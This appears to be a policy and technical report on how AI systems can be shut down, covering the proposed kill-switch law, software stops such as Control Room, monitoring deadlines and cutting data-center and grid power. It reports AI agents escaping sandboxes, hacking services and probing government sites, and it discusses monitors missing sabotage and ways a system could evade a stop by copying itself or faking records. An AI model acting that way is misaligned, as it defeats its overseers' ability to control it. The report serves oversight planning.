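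Six days after the order, four members of the House asked Lutnick for both. They also asked, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), whether unrestricted models had the same capability and who would decide when to restore access. Lieu, one of the four, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the next month, so it is possible to support a power to shut down AI and still object to how the government used one. Days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models, with protections against political favoritism.

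The bill has some of these protections. An order would have to be proportionate, the secretary would have to explain it to Congress, and a court could review it. But part of its trigger is very broad. A system counts as out of control if it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. One example is behaving contrary to instructions in a "high-stakes context", a term the bill does not define. AI models often fail to follow instructions exactly, so a hostile official could probably find a qualifying incident at any large developer, and the company would be offline while it appealed.

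The exception for testing creates the opposite problem. The Hugging Face break-in began in an internal test, so OpenAI could have argued that the bill did not apply. The government could have replied that an attack on another company's real systems is no longer a structured test. The dispute might have gone to court, but clearer wording in the bill could settle it beforehand. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) objects to kill switch proposals more generally, because it remains unclear who would use the switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified. The House bill names who would decide, but it is less complete on what could be shut down and when.

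Criminals or a foreign government could also try to steal the credentials that operate an off switch, or forge a shutdown order, to cut off a service that hospitals and network defenders rely on. The House bill limits this risk somewhat by leaving the controls with each company, so there would be no central government switch to capture. A large developer also needs some way to withdraw a faulty product in any case, as Anthropic did in June. But the bill has no procedure for checking that an order is genuine, which would be easy to add.

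Supporters answer that having no switch is also dangerous. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) points out that OpenAI's models operated unchecked on the internet for four days. TJ Marlin, who runs an AI security company, told Computer Weekly that the public shouldn't have to take a company's word that it can stop an autonomous system. He supports such a law in principle but thinks the bill leaves some issues unresolved. He also dislikes the term "kill switch" because, in his view, people need to be able to stop the harm, whether the machine is on or off.

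In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) criticizes the lack of a standard process for evaluating the risks of leading models and choosing proportionate remedies. The June case supports this criticism, because one reported jailbreak led to a worldwide withdrawal and agreeing on a repair took more than two weeks.

### Deciding and carrying out

The House bill only partly fits Colgan and colleagues' complaint that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would do it. It requires developers to keep a technical means of stopping the model, to confirm the shutdown and to submit to an inspection. If a large developer is running its own model and wants to comply, the bill covers most of what has to happen. Such a company can act within hours even without the bill, as happened in June.

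The complaint is much stronger when the developer has lost control or refuses to comply. The bill requires notice and an opportunity for a hearing before a fine, so fines could not force a quick shutdown. A company that ignored an order for as long as the June controls lasted would owe at most $360 million, which may not deter a developer that investors value at $965 billion. The secretary could ask the Attorney General to sue, but that would return the government to court, which Colgan and colleagues already consider the most realistic route.

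In the example of the agent on rented racks, the bill would help even less. The mid-sized firm that runs the agent probably earns less than $500 million from it, so the secretary could not give it an order without first changing the definition of a covered company. The developer would be covered but has no control over the agent. The secretary could at least subpoena the developer's license records and perhaps the colocation operator's lease, which would help find the racks.

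After that, the bill offers no means of turning them off. It places no duties on colocation operators, network carriers or electricity companies unless they sell a leading AI system themselves. A colocation operator would not have to keep anyone on call who can switch off a tenant's circuits, or practice switching them off, and the bill would not protect it from a lawsuit if the government was wrong about the tenant.

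## Stopping AI workloads by software command

A company that runs a model can usually stop it with software commands that end the jobs using it. This is the fastest method. It is also the most selective, because staff can end one training run without interrupting the public products or the building's other tenants. The chips stay on, undamaged and ready for other jobs. But the commands go through the company's own software, and someone with access to it has to be willing to give them.

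### The steps of a stop

One model may run as separate jobs that answer customers in several data centers, write code for the developer's staff and take part in experiments. Responders therefore start by listing every job that uses the model. The developer's scheduling software can supply most of the list, but its categories can be misleading. In July 2025 OpenAI engineers made a faulty change to a group of management computers that mainly handled low-priority jobs but also ran some public services. According to OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025), the fault disrupted one model for about 20 minutes and ChatGPT's search function for about 35. Shutting down the whole group as unimportant would have disrupted the same services.

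The next step is to cut off the model's output. A language model acts through the text it produces, including commands to its tools, so an agent can't take a new action without new output. Programs it has already started may keep running, however. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for customers who build agents on its models, warns that an action may finish before the monitoring software catches it. It advises customers to keep the records and compare what the agent did with what they asked for.

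Responders also have to end those leftover programs, and ordinary research computers already offer several ways to do this. Sigma2's *The Schrödinger job control facility*, a manual for users of Norway's national supercomputers, lists one command that stops a job and recovers its output files, and another that stops it and abandons the files. An operator can also suspend a job, which stops it executing but keeps it in memory, according to the software company Altair. This is a drawback if the job is dangerous, because it can be resumed quickly.

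An agent's credentials may still work from other machines, so responders also have to cancel them. MuleSoft, owned by Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that combines several of these steps. Axios reports that the operator can halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account, and that the product then blocks the agent's credentials. MuleSoft promises that the halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but no product can block credentials that nobody knows the agent has.

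The job must also stay stopped. Software on large computing clusters automatically restarts failed jobs, because hardware breaks often, and it may also restart a job that someone stopped on purpose. Responders need to mark the stop as deliberate in every system that can launch the job. In its guide, OpenAI tells customers not to retry a blocked task automatically, and it offers no general way to resume a conversation that its monitoring has stopped.

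The last decision in stopping a training run is whether to keep or delete its saved progress. Developers regularly save the state of a run in a file called a checkpoint, so a sudden stop loses only the work done since the last save. If a company saves every hour, a run on 200,000 chips loses at most 200,000 chip-hours, even if it has been going for months. Keeping the checkpoint allows the company to resume the run and investigators to study the model, but a thief who obtained it could also do both. Deleting it would destroy evidence.

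### OpenAI's Control Room

In November 2026 OpenAI announced a system that automates the middle of this sequence. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central program that tracks jobs across the company's research computers and can stop or pause them. The program connects to jobs that use a model's output, such as agents running during training, tests of finished models and data processing.

A job sends its requests to an inference engine, the software that runs the model. If monitoring software finds a problem, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room, OpenAI's control system. The next time the job makes a request, the engine checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report on the announcement.

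OpenAI states that output stops within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The delay comes from a cache, which temporarily stores recent permission checks so that the engine doesn't have to make a new one for every request. A job can keep running on an old permission until the cache updates. OpenAI is working to make the stop immediate. The 35 seconds don't include the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do, or to end any programs the agent has left running.

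Cutting off output also stalls reinforcement learning, an important kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for its successes, because the run needs a constant supply of new attempts. Pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from stored text, doesn't need them, so Control Room's permission check would probably not stop it. However, a model at that stage isn't using tools or taking actions, so it is a less likely target for an emergency shutdown.

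If Control Room breaks down, or someone turns it off or tampers with it, the engines reject every request until it is working again. This design, which engineers call failing closed, prevents an attacker from keeping a model running just by disabling the system that would stop it. But a single fault could also halt all the research that depends on Control Room.

According to OpenAI's page, the system covers every research job that uses model output, but 凤凰网 reports that it covers all research on the most advanced models and that other research is still being added. It doesn't cover public services such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI runs on a more centralized system with separate procedures for withdrawing a model, so the 35-second figure doesn't apply to them. The closest measured case for a public product is Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June, which took less than five hours, including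 any time the company spent working out how to comply.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, includes these controls in a wider plan for research, internal use and public release. OpenAI now trains its models without an internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the training job stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

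### Thirty minutes to clear an alert

Before Control Room, OpenAI had set a deadline for the human decision. Under the rules in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), automated monitors examine a model's internal activity, reasoning and tool use. If they find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. If those teams can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

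The rule favors stopping when the evidence is unclear, which is sensible because a short pause usually does less harm than a break-in. But OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors finding something concerning, so an hour could still pass before a pause even if everyone meets the targets. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the activity it covers.

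OpenAI told Axios that this monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before its models broke into Hugging Face. The monitoring was tested in practice on September 20, when an agent in a training run reached the public internet from an environment that should have been offline. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent first connected, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

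If the August rule applied to this alert, the stop came about two hours late. An automatic stop as fast as Control Room's, triggered when the staff member acknowledged the alert, would have ended the run within 16 minutes of the first contact. Control Room would have saved a lot of time if staff spent those two and a half hours struggling to end the job, but hardly any if they were still deciding whether to end it.

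Anthropic also uses AI to monitor AI. Its system can flag suspicious behavior, delay risky actions and alert staff, but Axios reports that the company has focused more on testing whether monitors can spot sabotage than on automatic shutdown. In its tests for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, Anthropic designed 40 simulated attacks and ran ten monitoring trials. The monitors missed 20 of the attacks in every trial and caught only eight in every trial. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, then spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed. Attacks designed to avoid detection are a harsh test, but a shutdown plan for loss of control has to allow for them, because even a fast stop command doesn't help if nobody notices the attack.

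### What OpenAI's pauses stopped

OpenAI has halted parts of its own work several times, which gives some evidence of how a voluntary stop works. In the smallest case, the company paused access to one model built for long-running tasks after staff using it saw failures that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company then built new tests, improved its monitoring and gave users more control before restoring limited access.

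The Hugging Face incident led to a much broader stop. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the same models had also hacked four other services. OpenAI immediately cut off its most advanced models' output in research clusters for any job that could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then reviewed the jobs one by one. Some could resume under the new controls, while others needed changes first.

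The two-week figure in news coverage of the pause covers only reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release. When OpenAI disclosed the pause on August 18, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many jobs involving Astra, an unreleased model that the company thought might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI moved safety research into the new, more secure environments first. Smaller training runs continued, so much of the hardware may have stayed in use.

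The September pause was wider because, after ending the run that had reached the internet, OpenAI also stopped all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), before resuming, OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the security gap and carry out further "red-teaming", in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of a run before continuing any reinforcement learning on their most advanced models.

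OpenAI resumed work 11 days after the incident, on October 1, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, with no internet access during training. OpenAI said it would not resume training the model involved in the incident. It announced the restart on October 23, about three weeks later, which shows how much outsiders depend on a company's word about whether its models are running.

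Both pauses mainly affected research and internal use, so they are weak evidence of how quickly OpenAI could withdraw a product with hundreds of millions of users. They are better evidence about recovery, where restarting the computers was a small part of the work and most of the delay came from fixing the security problem and checking each job. OpenAI also expects to need more pauses, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

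### Restarts and rehearsals

A careless restart can itself cause an outage. In one incident, an OpenAI safety mechanism paused some of the software that assigns computers to models. Other automated systems kept adding changes to a queue, based on outdated information. When the pause ended, the changes all ran at once and took several inference engines out of service. OpenAI said the disruption lasted about 30 minutes and affected many of its models. After an emergency shutdown, staff would need to clear such queues before restarting jobs in small groups.

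Companies can find some of these problems in advance by rehearsing shutdowns. OpenAI is building automated tests that repeatedly simulate attacks on its research environments. Those tests mostly show whether a model can get out, but a company also needs to know whether it can stop one that has. In a simple rehearsal, a company would start a harmless job, order it to stop without warning the staff on duty, record the time of its last output and check whether it restarts. Such a test might reveal a fault like the September failure. California's executive order of September 18 tells state officials to advance a kill switch for the most advanced models and to check regularly that it works.

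### When the command fails

A software stop requires the operator's cooperation. If a developer refuses, its cloud provider can suspend the account or shut down the rented servers. This would work for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their chips. The provider may not know which of the customer's jobs use the dangerous model, however, so it might have to stop them all. Google and Meta run many of their models on their own machines, which no outside provider can shut down.

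The method can also fail if an attacker, human or AI, has taken over the management system. Commands might then do nothing, or the screens might show that a job has ended while it is still running. Failing closed protects against a breakdown or tampering that the system detects, but not against a false record that looks normal. A cloud provider's controls offer some protection here too, if they use different accounts and staff from the developer's.

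Copies of a model outside the developer's control are the hardest to stop, because even a perfect Control Room can stop only the jobs connected to it. If someone has stolen the model, or the developer has released it for anyone to download, the developer can cancel the credentials it issued and warn cloud providers, but it can't end jobs on other people's computers.

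## Cutting all power to a single data center

Cutting the power stops a computer whatever its software is doing, so it can work when a software command fails. But data centers have backup power to keep them running when the grid supply fails, so anyone who wants to stop one has to cut that too.

### From the substation to the chip

Electricity usually reaches a large data center over two or more high-voltage lines, called feeds, which end at a substation that lowers the voltage. It then passes through the main switchgear, a set of large circuit breakers, to the uninterruptible power supplies (UPS), cabinets of electronics connected to batteries. Distribution units divide the power among the rows of racks, and power supplies in each rack convert it to the low voltage that chips use.

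Someone can open the circuit at each of these points:

| Where | Who can do it | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Utility's line or substation | The utility, often by remote control | The whole site, on batteries and then generators |
| Main switchgear, grid side | The operator's electricians | The same |
| Generators, with the grid already off | The operator's electricians | The whole site, until the batteries run out |
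| UPS output | The operator's electricians | Servers with a second power path |
| Distribution unit | The operator's technicians | Other rows, and racks with a second power path |
| Rack | The operator's or tenant's technicians | All other racks |

A breaker opens in a fraction of a second. Nearly all the delay comes from reaching the right people and finding the right breakers.

A technician cutting power could easily overlook the second power path. *Best Practices for Data Center Risk Mitigation in 2026* (Langer, 2026) describes how Equinix, a large colocation company, protects its sites. Proper redundancy requires at least two UPS systems, each on its own path with its own switches and distribution units. In the earlier example of an agent on rented racks, if a technician opened only one circuit, the servers might keep running on power from the other. Customers get this protection only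 if they connect their equipment to both paths, so opening the first circuit would shut down some racks.

### Why the generators start

When the grid supply fails, a fast electronic switch operates within a fraction of one cycle of the current (a cycle lasts a sixtieth of a second in the United States). The UPS starts drawing on its batteries and the generators receive a signal to start, according to Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, by an engineer who designs these systems for Amazon. The generators take over within seconds at Equinix's sites. The computers keep running throughout, as they did when data centers across northern Virginia switched to backup power in July 2026.

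The equipment can't distinguish a shutdown order from a storm. If a utility opens its breaker to stop an AI system, the generators start just as they would in any other power failure. To cut every source, the operator has to work in a different order:

1. Disable the generators' automatic start, and stop any that are already running.
2. Open the breakers on every grid feed.
3. Open the UPS outputs, or wait for the batteries to run down.
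4. Measure at the racks that both power paths are dead.

If the aim is only to stop the chips, opening every breaker in the distribution units is enough, even if the generators are still running, because the grid, the generators and the batteries all supply the racks through those units. However, a 100 MW site may have hundreds of them, and the cut has to include both power paths.

Some of the largest AI sites have backup power for only part of their load. At a site like this, opening the utility's breaker could stop most of the chips within minutes and end a training run. The backup power might still be enough to run several copies of a finished model, so responders would need to know which racks it supplies.

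### How long backup power lasts

Batteries only have to supply power until the generators are running, and most data centers have enough battery capacity for about 5 to 15 minutes at full load. The batteries last longer if the operator turns off some of the equipment.

Diesel lasts much longer. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, requires at least 12 hours of fuel on site, and many operators store enough for one to four days. Langer writes that Equinix's generators can power a whole facility for days or even weeks, although running for weeks would normally require fuel deliveries.

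The amounts are large. A liter of diesel contains about 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of energy, and a large generator converts 35 to 40% of it into electricity. It therefore burns 0.25 to 0.29 liters for each kWh it produces. At 0.27 liters, a site that draws 100 MW needs this much fuel a day:

100,000 kW × 24 hours × 0.27 liters per kWh = 648,000 liters

Operators usually state their reserves in hours at full load. At the 60 to 80% of capacity that AI sites typically draw, the same tanks last longer:

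| Reserve at full load | Diesel stored | Run time at 100 MW | At 80 MW | At 60 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 0.65 million liters | 24 hours | 30 hours | 40 hours |
| 48 hours | 1.3 million liters | 48 hours | 60 hours | 80 hours |
| 96 hours | 2.6 million liters | 96 hours | 120 hours | 160 hours |

Once its fuel tanks are empty, the site would need about 22 deliveries a day from 30,000-liter tanker trucks to keep running at full load. Police could easily stop the trucks at the gate, but a blockade would have no effect until the tanks ran out, which could take anywhere from a day to almost a week.

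Stopping diesel deliveries can end a training run that needs the whole site, but it's nearly useless against a single copy of a finished model. The 125 kW rack that might hold one copy could draw perhaps 250 kW, including cooling and other overheads. If whoever controlled the site turned everything else off, a diesel reserve sized to run 100 MW for 24 hours could supply that rack for 400 days. A big generator runs inefficiently at such a low load, and someone would have to move fuel between tanks, but even at half the efficiency the diesel would last more than six months.

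### The emergency power-off button

Firefighters have long needed to cut the electricity before they spray water. EC&M's *Exploring Requirements for Information Technology Equipment* (2006) explains that shutting off a building's main supply protects them everywhere except the computer room, where the UPS keeps the equipment live. Many computer rooms therefore have an emergency power-off control, often a large red button near the door. It trips the breakers that feed the computers and their cooling.

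In the United States, the requirement for a shutdown button comes from Article 645 of the National Electrical Code, a model code that states and cities adopt. According to EC&M's *2011 NEC and Information Technology Equipment*, one way to avoid the button is to use an approved shutdown procedure, which is allowed at sites whose computers must run continuously for reasons such as public safety or business continuity. Such a site needs qualified staff available at all hours to meet the fire crew and explain how to disconnect the power.

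The other way to avoid the button is not to use Article 645 at all. The article allows cheaper and more flexible wiring in return for the button and some other precautions, so a designer who follows the standard wiring rules doesn't need them. In *Understanding the 2026 NEC Changes to Article 645*, a building official who posts as jar546 points out that the draft of the 2026 edition kept this choice. The official had enforced the button requirement for years without realizing that it was optional, and no designer had ever objected on those grounds.

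Other rules partly fill this gap. The California Code of Regulations' *Disconnecting Means* requires a way to disconnect the computers and cooling in these rooms, with an exception. A federal security standard calls for shutoff switches that authorized staff can reach and others cannot use. Organizations outside the federal government may treat the standard as optional, as Texas's Tarleton State University does in *PE-10*.

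Operators dislike the emergency power-off button because it can undo all their other precautions at once. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *NEC 645 Might Not be for You* reports that IT managers dread it as a single point of failure. Industry studies cited by EC&M found that errors, faults and sabotage involving these systems caused almost ten times as many disruptions as legitimate use did. People have mistaken the button for a door release, according to IEEE's *Identifying and Eliminating Single Points of Failure* (2017). TechTarget's *What is an emergency power off (EPO) button?* recommends a clear label and a lift-up cover, preferably with an alarm. Since 2011 the National Electrical Code has also allowed operators to put the control elsewhere, such as in a security center that is always staffed.

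The button has two big advantages for an AI shutdown. It cuts the circuit after the batteries, so backup power can't keep the computers running. And if its wires run directly to the breakers, an agent that controls the site's software can't block it. Its main drawback is that each button covers one whole room or zone. In a colocation data center, pressing it could stop every tenant there, and on a campus with many halls, someone would need to press many buttons.

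Whoever cuts the power also has to get into the building. Equinix data centers have five layers of security between the street and a customer's equipment, starting with the front door and ending with a locked cage or cabinet. Police with a court order would get through much faster with the staff's help, and they would need that help anyway to identify the right switches.

### The fire in Strasbourg

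The best-documented attempt to cut every source of power in an emergency took place in France on March 10, 2021. A fire broke out shortly after midnight at a site in Strasbourg that belonged to OVH, a large hosting company. BEA-RI's *Rapport d'enquête sur l'incendie au sein du centre de stockage de données* (2022), the official accident investigation, gives this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
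| 00:35 | The fire alarm goes off |
| 00:58 | The order goes out to cut the site's power |
| 01:13 | OVH cuts backup power to the burning building |
| 01:28 | OVH cuts backup power to the three other buildings in use |
| 01:50 | The grid company cuts the supply remotely, at its own substation |
| 02:14 | The burning building still has current |
| 03:28 | The site has no current left |

By this count, full isolation took almost three hours from the alarm and two and a half from the order. The investigators consider the site electrically safe from about 02:30, about an hour and a half after the order, when firefighters began using large amounts of water. By then the whole building was in flames and the fire was spreading to neighboring buildings.

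Firefighters had arrived to find electric arcs more than a meter long around the door of the power room, according to TechRadar's *Remember the OVHcloud data center fire?*. The site had no main cut-off that was easily reachable during a fire, and its own substations were too close to the flames. The grid company had already said that its staff couldn't work on the substation that fed the burning building, because OVH owned it, so the company had to cut the supply further upstream.

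The backup equipment added to the delay. The generators would start automatically when the grid supply went off, despite the fire, so OVH's staff had to disable them first. After that, the batteries could still supply current, and nobody on site knew exactly for how long. The investigators later estimated about 20 minutes.

An AI shutdown without a fire would be easier in some ways, because electricians could walk up to the switches. But OVH wanted the power off, and its technicians helped the fire service. An operator who disagreed with the order could cause a much longer delay just by withholding that help. The Strasbourg site also had only two 20-kilovolt lines and was far smaller than a modern AI campus.

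BEA-RI recommended that OVH write procedures for making the electrical equipment safe and practice them. It also concluded that a data center should be able to disconnect from the grid without waiting for an outside company. OVH (2022) replied that it had introduced emergency procedures for cutting power quickly and rewritten its electrical documents so that fire crews could understand them. It was also working on remote switches for separate zones, so that customers in unaffected parts of a site would keep power during an incident. The same switches could stop one AI customer's hall and leave the others running.

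### Stopping the cooling

If responders can't reach the electrical switches, they may be able to stop the cooling pumps or chillers. The chips then heat up, slow down to prevent damage and finally shut off.

How long this takes depends mostly on how much coolant the system holds. Suppose a water circuit holds 500 liters for each 125 kW rack. If the pumps keep running but the outdoor equipment stops removing heat, the water warms by 30°C in about eight minutes. If the pumps stop as well, hot coolant stays at the chips, which may overheat much sooner. A site with large tanks of chilled water could last much longer.

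Stopping the cooling is less reliable than opening a breaker. Chips slow down when they overheat, and slower chips produce less heat, so a model may keep answering at reduced speed. Whoever controls the site could also turn off most of the racks and use the remaining cooling for a few. The heat may damage other equipment in the hall, including other tenants' equipment. A water company could shut off the supply to a site that cools by evaporation, but many sites recirculate the same water, so a shutoff would have little effect on them.

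### Orderly or abrupt

In an orderly shutdown, staff end the jobs, let the storage systems finish writing, turn off the servers and then open the breakers. This can take several minutes to hours. An abrupt cut takes less than a second once someone is at the right switch, but it erases everything in the computers' working memory and can leave a file partly saved.

Losing data is usually a bigger risk than damaging the chips. According to EC&M's *Protecting Information Technology Equipment and the NEC*, accidentally using a power-off switch can destroy or corrupt data. TechTarget adds that an improper shutdown may prolong the outage. Most servers survive a sudden loss of power, but in a hall with thousands of machines, some old disks and power supplies will probably fail to restart.

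The operator also has to restart in the right order, with cooling before computers and storage before the jobs that depend on it. According to Power Magazine, staff have to switch some backup systems back to the grid by hand. If the whole site returned at once, the sudden demand could disturb the local grid, so the operator needs to bring it back in stages.

An orderly shutdown has the serious drawback of giving an uncontrolled AI system time to react. If the system noticed other jobs ending, it could use the remaining minutes to copy itself or delete evidence. Responders can reduce this risk by disconnecting the site's network cables first. If the system is confined to known racks, they can cut power to those racks abruptly, then shut down the rest of the building in an orderly way if necessary. However, an abrupt power cut erases the machines' working memory, which may contain the best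 record of what the system was doing.

### Campuses with their own power plants

A utility has even less control over a site that generates its own electricity. In Utah, Caterpillar is installing 4 GW of gas generators for a single data center campus, more than the city of Austin, Texas, uses, according to New Labor Forum's *Will the Data Center Boom Make the Climate Go Bust?* (2026). A planned complex in Texas would have four nuclear reactors and three gas plants. By contrast, a utility, Entergy, owns the three gas plants under construction for a Meta data center in Louisiana, so it should be able to disconnect the site from them.

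404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build* reports that a builder can finish a data center in under a year, while new power generation to supply it could take a decade. Many campuses will therefore depend at least partly on the grid for years, and a shutdown there has to cut both grid and on-site power.

At a self-powered campus, the people who can turn off the generators work for the campus or for a company that supplies it. If they work for a supplier, authorities have another firm to approach if the AI company won't act. For example, Malik reports that Joulent and Chevron are developing a 2.67 GW campus in West Texas that must meet Microsoft's demand for 99.999% reliability. That allows about five minutes of interruption a year, so the site will need enough spare equipment to maintain full power when one generator is turned off.

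Gas is easier to cut off than diesel because a site can store little of it. A gigawatt of gas generation burns roughly 250,000 cubic meters an hour, more than ordinary tanks could supply for long. If the pipeline company closed the valve, the generators would stop once the pressure in the pipe beyond it fell too low, probably within minutes or hours. But the company would need a legal reason to act, and the same pipe might supply homes or a public power station. Some campuses also have diesel generators or liquefied gas in reserve.

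Batteries can complicate the cut even at a site without a conventional backup system. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, power swings from the AI chips strained the gas turbines so much that some cracked, a source told Malik. The company installed batteries to absorb the swings. Such batteries could keep some racks running after the turbines stop, depending on how the site connects them.

Cutting off the fuel supply would not work for a data center powered by a nuclear plant, because a reactor can run for a year or more between refuelings. Responders would instead have to open the breakers between the plant and the computers. The operators would then have to reduce the reactor's output or shut it down, and its fuel would still need cooling afterward. Any plan to disconnect the data center would therefore have to leave the reactor's safety systems with their own reliable power supply.

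## Taking a region's data centers off the grid at once

When a utility disconnects one data center, the rest of the grid can usually absorb the change. If it disconnected dozens in the same minute, power stations would be producing much more electricity than customers were using, and the disturbance could affect people who had nothing to do with the AI system. Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers, has had three accidental mass disconnections since 2024. The largest, on July 22, 2026, took about 3,800 MW of demand off the grid in under two minutes, roughly the average use of 3.2 million American homes.

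### Why supply and load have to match

A grid's wires store almost no electricity, so power stations have to match what customers use from second to second. In most stations, steam, hot gas or falling water drives a turbine, which turns a generator. These generators turn in step across a connected grid, and their speed sets the frequency of the current. In North America, the frequency should be 60 cycles a second, or 60 hertz (Hz).

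If a large load disappears, the turbines still receive as much steam or water as before, but the generators meet less resistance, so they speed up and the frequency rises. The weight of the spinning machines slows the rise at first, and within seconds automatic controls called governors start to reduce the flow of steam or water. Over the next few minutes, the grid operator orders some power stations to produce less until the frequency returns to 60 Hz.

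A sudden loss of load also raises the voltage, the electrical pressure that pushes current along the lines. Heavy current makes the voltage drop along the lines, so utilities install capacitor banks to raise it. When the load disappears, the voltage no longer drops as much, but the capacitors keep raising it until staff or automatic protection switch them off. Unlike frequency, which is almost the same everywhere on a connected grid, voltage can be too high around one substation and normal at another 100 km away.

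### July 22, 2026

PJM Interconnection operates the largest grid in the United States, covering all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C. The utility Dominion Energy owns the failed line. Both companies' preliminary findings appear in Wharton (2026), *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*.

The incident began with a short circuit on a 230-kilovolt line, where a wire had pulled out of the metal sleeve that held it. Badly tightened bolts had apparently let the sleeve overheat. Protective equipment disconnected the line within two or three cycles of the current, about a twentieth of a second. Many faults, such as those caused by lightning, clear by themselves, so the breakers at each end of a line automatically try to reconnect it. This fault was permanent, so each attempt brought back the short circuit.

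| Time (a.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:56:09 | The line disconnects, reconnects at once and disconnects again |
| 7:56:25 and 7:56:30 | Each end tries again and fails |
| 7:56:33 | Data centers drawing 2,970 MW leave the grid |
| 7:57:25 and 7:57:30 | Each end makes a last attempt, then stays disconnected |
| 7:57:40 | Data centers drawing another 1,099 MW leave |
| 7:57:40 to 7:59:55 | Three more capacitor banks go off and two reactors, coils that lower the voltage, come on |
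| About 8:06 | PJM is back within its limit for imbalance |

The first data centers disconnected from the grid because of the voltage dips. According to PJM, their disconnection raised the voltage, and the high voltage caused the second group to disconnect. The final dips may also have contributed, since the second group disconnected only ten seconds after the last failed attempt to reconnect the line.

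The two losses add up to 4,069 MW, but load across PJM fell by a net 3,779 MW, from 99,984 to 96,205, a drop of 3.8% according to Utility Dive. Dominion measured a drop of 3,869 MW in its own area, or 22% of its load. The figures may differ because some sites returned before others left, or because the meters updated at slightly different moments.

The frequency peaked at 60.092 Hz. Much of the surplus flowed to neighboring grids, as PJM's exports rose from 2,119 MW to 5,304 MW in half a minute. *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that a private network of 1.4 million sensors recorded voltage disturbances along the eastern United States and as far as Chicago. PJM ordered power stations to produce less and recovered its balance within nine minutes, while the rules allow 30. The data centers moved their load back to the grid within 30 minutes.

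The event is encouraging for anyone planning a regional shutdown, because the grid survived the unplanned loss of more than a fifth of one utility's load without a significant loss of reliability. But it would have been nearly useless as a way to stop AI, because the sites switched to backup power automatically and their computers kept running. According to Dominion's slides, one data center also fed current back into the broken line three times, so crews carrying out a shutdown would have to check that a disconnected line is really dead.

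### The events of 2024 and 2025

Data centers in Dominion's area also dropped about 1,500 MW of load on July 10, 2024, and about the same amount on February 17, 2025. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces reliability standards for the grid, investigated the 2024 event, the better documented of the two, in its *Incident Review*.

That evening a lightning arrester, a device that protects a line from voltage surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line. The line's automatic attempts to reconnect produced six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds and cut the local voltage to 25–40% of normal. The frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle. The voltage rose to 7% above normal, and operators switched off capacitor banks to bring it down.

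NERC interviewed the data centers' owners to find out why so much load had disconnected at once. Ordinary battery systems return the load to the grid moments after a dip. Some sites instead use a heavy flywheel that keeps a generator turning while a diesel engine starts, and staff usually have to reconnect these sites by hand. But most of the load disconnected because the sites' control systems count dips. If they count a set number in a set time, typically three in a minute, the site moves to backup power and stays there until someone switches it back. About 1,260 MW disconnected at the third dip and stayed off the grid for hours.

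The July 2026 line failure produced almost the same series of dips, so counters may have played a part again, though PJM has so far attributed the transfer more generally to how the sites respond to voltage disturbances. In both investigated cases, the grid's protective equipment worked correctly, and the customers' own settings caused the loss. CIGRE US National Committee's *NGN Webinar* (2025) lists similar events on other grids, with a loss of about 1,500 MW in Texas and three data center events in Ireland, the largest of 321 MW.

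### If both Virginia clusters left together

Most of northern Virginia's data centers are in two clusters. Demand has peaked at 4,248 MW in the Loudoun County cluster and 2,186 MW in the Prince William County cluster, though not at the same time. If an order took both off the grid at once, at their peaks, the grid would lose 6,434 MW of demand, about 70% more than it lost in July 2026.

The earlier events allow a rough estimate of what would happen to the frequency:

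frequency rise = load lost × (rise in an earlier event ÷ load lost in that event)

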